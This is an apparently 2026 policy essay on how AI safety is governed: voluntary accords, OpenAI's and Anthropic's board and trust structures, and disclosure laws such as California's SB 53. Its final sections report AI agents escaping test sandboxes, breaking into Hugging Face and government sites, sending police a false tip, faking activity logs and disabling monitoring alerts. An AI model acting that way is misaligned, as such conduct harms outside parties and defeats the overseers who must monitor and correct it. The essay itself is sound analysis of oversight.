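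The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since companies might have run the same tests and bug bounties anyway. They do show that about 18 months after the first companies signed, an outsider could confirm about half of what the companies had promised. This is a serious weakness for promises meant to reassure the public. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the White House set up no way to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done.

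At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define the risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below a threshold that the company itself had set. Outsiders could easily see whether a company had published a framework, but nobody had the power to punish one that ignored its threshold.

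### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the Accord does not apply only to machines smarter than people. Each company agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

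1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that stop it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from these teams and auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

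The companies will also meet regularly to update their standards. The accord, quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The signatories say they are committed to the steps whether or not that happens.

Nobody enforces the Accord, and it sets no penalty. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. He was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety but did not say who might sit on it, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

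The four layers would still improve any company that lacked them. Several signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached or hacked systems outside a test, and working controls might have caught this sooner. But the auditors would check whether the controls work as intended by each company's own standards. The Accord sets no common limit on how dangerous a model may become and no rule about when to stop. Webindia123's account mentions no duty to publish the auditors' findings.

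Internal teams also need managers who listen to them. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The best argument for the fourth layer is that a board committee might have acted on such warnings if it had heard them directly.

Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu writes that Sacks treated the Accord as if the work were done. If the government agrees with Sacks, the Accord could delay the laws its text mentions.

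### The Paris Call of November 2026

Six weeks later, President Macron of France hosted the signing of a wider declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society organizations as signatories on 9 November. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The declaration stayed open to new signatures, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It listed nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which was on the earlier list.

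*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord, so they had not rejected all joint pledges. But when several pledges are on offer, a company can choose the ones that suit it.

Parts of the text go further than the Accord. Developers commit to disclosing known risks and to building ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare.

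Elsewhere the wording gives companies wide discretion. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. The official copies also differ on verification. The Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list it among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy leaves it out. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits.

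### What voluntary accords can do

Companies can sign an accord far sooner than Congress can normally pass a law. The White House Accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay. That speed matters a great deal if decisive AI may be only a few years away. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and can work across countries with different legal systems. People would probably listen to employees and journalists who quote an accord back to a company. In a September poll that The Straits Times cites, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

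An agreement without penalties may be enough if the race resembles a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma and outside auditors publish findings that reassure each company about the others.

In the three-company example, however, each company does better by carrying on whatever the others do, and signing a pledge that has no penalty changes none of the numbers. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues similarly that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. Wang and colleagues also warn that a public pledge can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing.

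Nobody outside the companies knows which kind of race this is, and it may differ from one company to another. Altman and Musk's favourable response to Amodei is weak evidence for a stag hunt, since praising a proposal is much easier than pausing. An assurance contract would provide better evidence. A government could draft a modest one, such as a month of outside testing before every major release, that would become binding once all six of the Accord's companies had signed. A company that refused would have to explain why it would not accept a rule that also bound its rivals.

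The existing accords could also become easier to check without any new law. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they have done to meet each part. If the White House Accord's signatories adopted that rule, their first reports would be due at the end of March 2027.

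## Independent boards, trusts and nonprofit control

OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger arrangements than independent board committees before the White House Accord asked for such committees. At both companies, a legally separate body chooses most or all of the directors. Such a body could stop a company from rewriting its own safety framework at will, but only if it can use its powers when managers, staff and investors all want something else.

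### How a board can bind a company

A board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the company's largest decisions. To hold managers to a costly safety promise, directors need a legal duty that lets them put safety ahead of profit. Directors of an ordinary American company work mainly for its stockholders, while directors of a nonprofit owe their loyalty to its mission. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, a form that falls between the two. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public purpose in its charter.

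This balancing duty protects directors who want to spend money on safety, but it does little to force reluctant directors to do so. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, so people whom a dangerous model might harm have no such right. The stockholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

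Directors also need the power to dismiss managers, and managers have to believe that the board would use it. They are unlikely to believe this if firing a popular chief executive would wreck the company.

Another weakness is that most directors work part-time and get their information from the managers they supervise. A manager who wants to avoid a veto can tell them about a plan too late for them to stop it.

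Finally, a director who owns shares loses money by delaying a product. A company can solve this by appointing directors who own none, but others with a financial stake can still put pressure on the board. Staff with valuable shares can leave, investors can withhold their next payment, and a partner that supplies computing power can offer to take over the work. Frontier developers are especially exposed because they depend on researchers whom any rival would hire. Short timelines increase the pressure, because anyone who expects decisive AI within two years will think a few months of turmoil could give another developer the lead.

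### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and its duty was to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In November 2023, three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders with no shares in the company.

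On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. They had not warned the staff. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard only just before the public did.

Brockman resigned that day. Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the board to reverse its decision, but it appointed its second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and the staff said Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them too. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The threat worked, as Fortune (2026) recounts, and by the following Wednesday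 Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

According to the staff letter, the directors had told managers that letting the company collapse "would be consistent with the mission". That could have been a correct reading of a nonprofit board's duty. But once Microsoft had offered to hire all the staff, the board's most drastic power was useless, because closing OpenAI would only have moved the same researchers to a company without that mission.

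There is a good case that the board acted badly. It made a serious accusation against a popular chief executive without evidence, which gave employees no reason to support it. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry, without letting Altman respond and without warning the people most affected. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to worries about product safety or the pace of development. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended.

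The former directors give a different account. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had withheld information for years, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors kept their plan secret because they expected him to organize against them if he found out. Sutskever later testified that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. OpenAI's new board answered Toner's accusations by pointing to the review, but the public has seen only a short summary of it, which does not settle whether Altman misled the directors.

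Others think the board had too little power to prevail. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and many stood to lose a great deal of money if the company collapsed. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. Given these pressures, the dismissal might have failed even if the board had explained it carefully.

Secrecy probably helped the board for a few hours but then deprived it of the support it needed for the rest of the week. A board that may one day have to dismiss a chief executive could decide in advance who will investigate, what evidence it will show the staff and who will take over. It could also ask large partners to promise, as a condition of investing, not to recruit the staff for some months after a dismissal, although competition law limits such agreements.

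### OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's effort to restructure to this crisis. The company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, not to object. The two officials obtained 20 concessions, and OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest.

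The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares rather than from its 26%. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The memorandum also sets these terms:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
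- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board, has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material cut in its own special rights.

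The rule on safety decisions is much stricter than the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. The committee's power also prevents OpenAI from clearing a dangerous model for release just by loosening its Preparedness Framework. The agreement has some legal force, since a San Francisco court settles disputes and neither side can terminate it alone.

In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the company's first proposal. In Audacy's report, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he says, there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit tried to do so in November 2023 but failed, so the attempt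 does little to weaken his argument.

The two boards have almost the same members. Nine directors sit on both, including Altman and Taylor, who chairs both. If the company's board approves something reckless, most of the people who could overrule it will have just voted on it. The memorandum's remedy is to train these directors annually on their separate duties, which seems feeble. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the two newest dual directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The company's board decides for itself which of its directors count as independent.

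### The safety committee's first year

The committee has used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice formally asked the company to delay models, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said the company had not resisted. This is the best evidence against Weissman's view, although OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee intervened.

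The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to one of the company's evaluations on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about any of these events.

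Even a well-informed committee might have been unsure of its authority. Its clearest power is to halt releases, but these models were still in testing. Its right of approval also covers model development, but OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security", so an outsider can't tell whether resuming a risky test would need the committee's consent. The members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

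On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

Christiano brings technical knowledge to the OpenAI nonprofit board and says he owns no OpenAI shares. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year, lower than his November estimate, and 15% over three years. He asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results" rather than by his presence on the board.

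Many of the replies were sceptical. One reader argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the reader themselves, to behave with low integrity. Others complained that Christiano, a respected independent voice, would now be more guarded in public. Another reader thought it reasonable for some people to give up their public voice to influence a powerful institution, as long as others stay outside. That seems right, but it means outsiders will learn less from Christiano's silence than they would have before he joined.

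### Checking the critics' report card

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the restructuring published a year after the deal, grades OpenAI on its obligations. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It is a campaigning document, and the memorandum supports some of its claims better than others.

The *Report Card* is right that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and Christiano, do not sit on the company's board. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have one such director besides Kolter. Christiano's appointment came about seven weeks before that deadline, though the *Report Card* complains that it came at the last minute.

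The *Report Card* misses a stronger objection, which is that Christiano's appointment may not meet California's condition. The text requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, this may mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. If one of those directors had left the company's board, fewer people would serve on both boards, whereas adding Christiano left that number unchanged. The condition in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) is looser. It requires two directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies it.

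The memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever staff and services the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. The *Report Card* wrongly claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the safety committee properly. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee has no staff, the Foundation's directors may never have asked for any, in which case they would be as much to blame as the company.

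The *Report Card* also criticizes OpenAI for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission. The memorandum preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and covers safety in separate clauses, so a change of wording elsewhere would not by itself break the agreement. The *Report Card* also alleges "self-dealing", citing evidence from the Musk trial that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. These stakes are directly relevant to whether directors are free of financial interest, but they do not prove that Altman steered any contract.

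### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave people with no other role in the company the power to choose some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold Class T stock, a special class that has no economic value but lets them elect and remove those directors. The number of seats they control grew in stages to a majority of the board. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. Christiano was one of the first five and left in 2024 to work for the government.

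Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the company's prospectus as described in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace those directors with others who would overrule the chief executive. They do receive advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

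The trust has not always used its power to elect directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board as it stood in early October, before the public offering. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, and investors had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust was entitled to elect a majority, four of the seven directors, but had filled only three of its seats because the trustees had not replaced a director who resigned in May. That left three directors on each side. The chief executive could break most ties, so Dario Amodei could have won a vote that split along these lines.

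Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the trustees are the right people for the job, writing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In October its four members were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are well placed to resist pressure because they don't need Anthropic's money or approval. But to judge whether a model is safe to release, they would depend heavily on what the company told them.

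Anthropic's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. They called this a failsafe, since trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or eccentric, and someone needs to be able to remove them. But the investors who would hold that power would also lose the most from a long pause.

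*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online critique, objected that the public could not tell whether stockholders could overrule or abolish the trust. loops looked for the override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and did not find it. The certificate allows the trust's special stock to be converted into ordinary shares only if the trust agrees. The override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The trust gives outsiders little reassurance if they cannot see the conditions under which it can be overridden.

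### What the public offering changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus, filed on 26 October, introduced a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of every director whom the trust does not choose. A company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders holds that share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that public stockholders can never have more than 49.9% of the vote. If most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public does. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining.

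The founders' controlling vote protects Anthropic from investors who might want to reverse an expensive safety decision, but this protection depends on the founders, who are insiders. Each owns about 240 million shares, although they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. According to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026), they may also name ranked successors in confidence, so the public may not know who is next in line for a share of the controlling vote.

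The offering also seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. In June, Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, with employees receiving their own class of voting stock for a limited set of matters. If he is right, Anthropic's staff now have a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff improvised in 2023. Requiring both groups to agree is better than letting either act alone, but they work in the same building, own stock in the same company and probably hold similar beliefs about how soon decisive AI will arrive, so they are likely to be wrong at the same time.

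Because the trust elects most of the board, stock exchange rules class Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from some requirements for independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and governance committee. The trust was meant to make the board more independent, but it has allowed an executive onto a committee from which the rules would normally exclude her. The safety and risk committee has a stronger claim to independence because the trust chose both its members, the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell.

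### Who can undo each arrangement, and how fast it works

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The Foundation's board chooses all of them | The trust chooses a majority, and the founders' share normally decides the rest |
| Overlap with the company's board | Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors | None of the four trustees |
| What directors may weigh in safety decisions | Only the mission | Stockholders' interests, affected people and the public purpose |
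| Direct power to halt a release | The Foundation's safety committee | None for the trustees |
| Who can weaken the arrangement | The Foundation's board, after notifying the attorney general | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

OpenAI's device is harder to revoke from outside. Investors can't vote the Foundation out, and OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the attorney general's consent. The danger is that the Foundation's own board could give up the Foundation's special shares, which the memorandum allows, and most of that board also runs the company. The attorney general would probably get 21 days' notice, which wouldn't in itself let the state block the move but would give it time to go to court. No public official has a comparable role at Anthropic, where the people who can overrule the trustees include the managers the trustees are supposed to check.

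OpenAI's safety committee can also act faster. It could stop a release the day it learned of a problem, without dismissing anyone, so its threat is much easier to carry out than the old board's was in 2023. Anthropic's trustees would have to work through directors, and if the chief executive resisted, they could face a staff revolt like OpenAI's. But unlike the committee's members, they would not be judging their own earlier votes. To combine these strengths, OpenAI could move several dual directors off the company's board, and Anthropic could let a committee of trust-elected directors halt a release on its own authority.

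Investors may soon put pressure on OpenAI's arrangement, since the company is reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner. One expert told Fortune that if the structure made it hard to get a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

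## Published safety records and laws that require them

OpenAI's safety committee twice asked the company to delay models, which the public knows only because the committee's chair testified about it in a lawsuit. A board can stop something dangerous, or fail to stop it, without anyone outside the company finding out. Published safety records give outsiders something they can check, and several governments now require companies to publish them.

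### How disclosure binds a company

A public record lets people compare what a company promised with what it did. In August 2025, for example, Elon Musk's xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model acts on its own, as coding models often do.

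People could have this argument only because xAI had published both the limit and the score. But no American law required xAI to stay within its own limit, and it could have avoided the embarrassment by publishing neither number.

A disclosure law can make silence a violation and penalize false statements or broken promises. In the penalty formula, publication raises the chance of detection and the law supplies the fine.

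### California's SB 53

The first American law of this kind was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the law works as follows:

1. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall only on "large" developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.
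2. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company tests for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally.
3. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
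4. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. It can include this in a system card, a published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.
5. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The public doesn't see these summaries.
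6. It must report any "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.
7. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.
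8. A violation can cost up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty.

The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

The duty to comply with a published framework does the most to hold a company to its word, because it makes a previously voluntary promise legally binding. But SB 53 sets almost no minimum standard for what a company must promise, and the company can loosen its framework without advance notice and explain the change up to a month later.

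The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. It also covers death or injury from losing control of a model or from unauthorized access to its weights. The only near miss it covers is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to elicit such deception.

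An earlier draft was stricter. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The law's first public test came five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) presented the model as OpenAI's most capable coding agent to date. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the High category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework.

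The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken that framework and therefore the law. At the High level, the framework called for safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release.

OpenAI answered that it was "confident in our compliance", as *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It judged from indirect tests and its own experts' opinions that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but admitted it had no definitive way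 to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

Several outside readers found the wording unambiguous, including Zvi Mowshowitz, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. The critics seem to be right about the timing. OpenAI could have amended the framework and given its reasons before releasing the model, but it instead clarified the rule in the safety report published with the model. That does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law.

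SB 53's good-faith exemption covers only statements. If a court read OpenAI's framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading could excuse what it said about compliance, but would not clearly excuse releasing the model without the safeguards.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether anyone with the power to settle the question was investigating it.

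Still, the law meant that OpenAI also risked a fine for misreading its own framework, whereas a year earlier it would have risked only embarrassment. The threat of a fine for breaking promises also gives companies a reason to promise less.

Anthropic seems to have responded to this incentive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, calls the compliance document much thinner and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. SB 53 therefore did not cover Anthropic's most detailed promises, including the promise to pause that it dropped in February.

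Gallagher also gives the case for a flexible law. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best safety standards. Gallagher accepts this but suggests that a third party could write them. In American financial reporting, an expert nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules, so companies do not choose the standards by which auditors judge them.

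### New York, the European Union and federal pre-emption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The legislature's original bill defined an incident more broadly than California's law does. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, from the San Francisco Public Press, quotes the bill's test as "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which could include events that had not yet hurt anyone.

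The European Union's AI Act applies to models offered in Europe, wherever their developer is based. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this. Companies that sign the code write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. Those that refuse, as Meta did, must still obey the Act.

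| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
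| Enforcer | California's Attorney General | New York's Attorney General | European Commission |

The European fine can be much larger than the American ones. A company with a yearly turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million. However, the AI Act excludes research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover a model that escapes from a test. The public also sees less than the AI Office does. Under the code, companies need only publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

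A company can rewrite its own policy but cannot repeal a state law. Congress could override such a law, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In November 2025, some lawmakers tried to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill. California's Rob Bonta and other state attorneys general, a bipartisan coalition of 36 according to his office, opposed the provision in a letter. The following month, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

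On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pre-empt state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification to replace them. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* described Congress as deadlocked. The article also reports that OpenAI had backed laws in New York and Illinois with stronger requirements than California's, hoping that matching state laws would become a national standard.

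### Who disclosed the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI days later connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

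More incidents became public over the next three months.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | A breach at Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Another OpenAI model had escaped a test environment and posted on GitHub | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models had carried out the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI |
| Late July to 6 August | Models from Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorized access to outside systems | Anthropic and Meta |
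| 4 September | OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language website in May | Reuters |
| 23–25 September | OpenAI's agents had targeted an Australian government health site and US government websites | The New York Times and the BBC |
| 12 October | An Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder | Officials, as ABC News reported |

The press reports of September and October appear in Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, and a lawsuit by four nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer, writes that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

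OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the GitHub incident itself and for admitting its role in the Hugging Face breach when no law required it to. It published a technical report on 26 August and let outside investigators examine part of what had happened. When KQED wrote about the breach in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a failure to contain a model. KQED warned that the others might have failures they had not disclosed, and Meta's announcement, which SHOOTonline carried from the Associated Press on 7 August, proved it right.

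SB 53 played no part in these disclosures. At a legislative committee hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The San Francisco news site Mission Local also quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, as saying it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Snow was probably right about most of the definition, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The category for deceptive models is less clear. The law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, which doesn't fit that exclusion, although KQED writes that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. Later in August, investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That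 looks like deception aimed at monitoring, but the state would also have had to decide that it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

In early October, OpenAI disclosed that it had found that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The agents were doing work for the company rather than taking a test. OpenAI may have reported this to the state, but the public would not know, because such reports are confidential.

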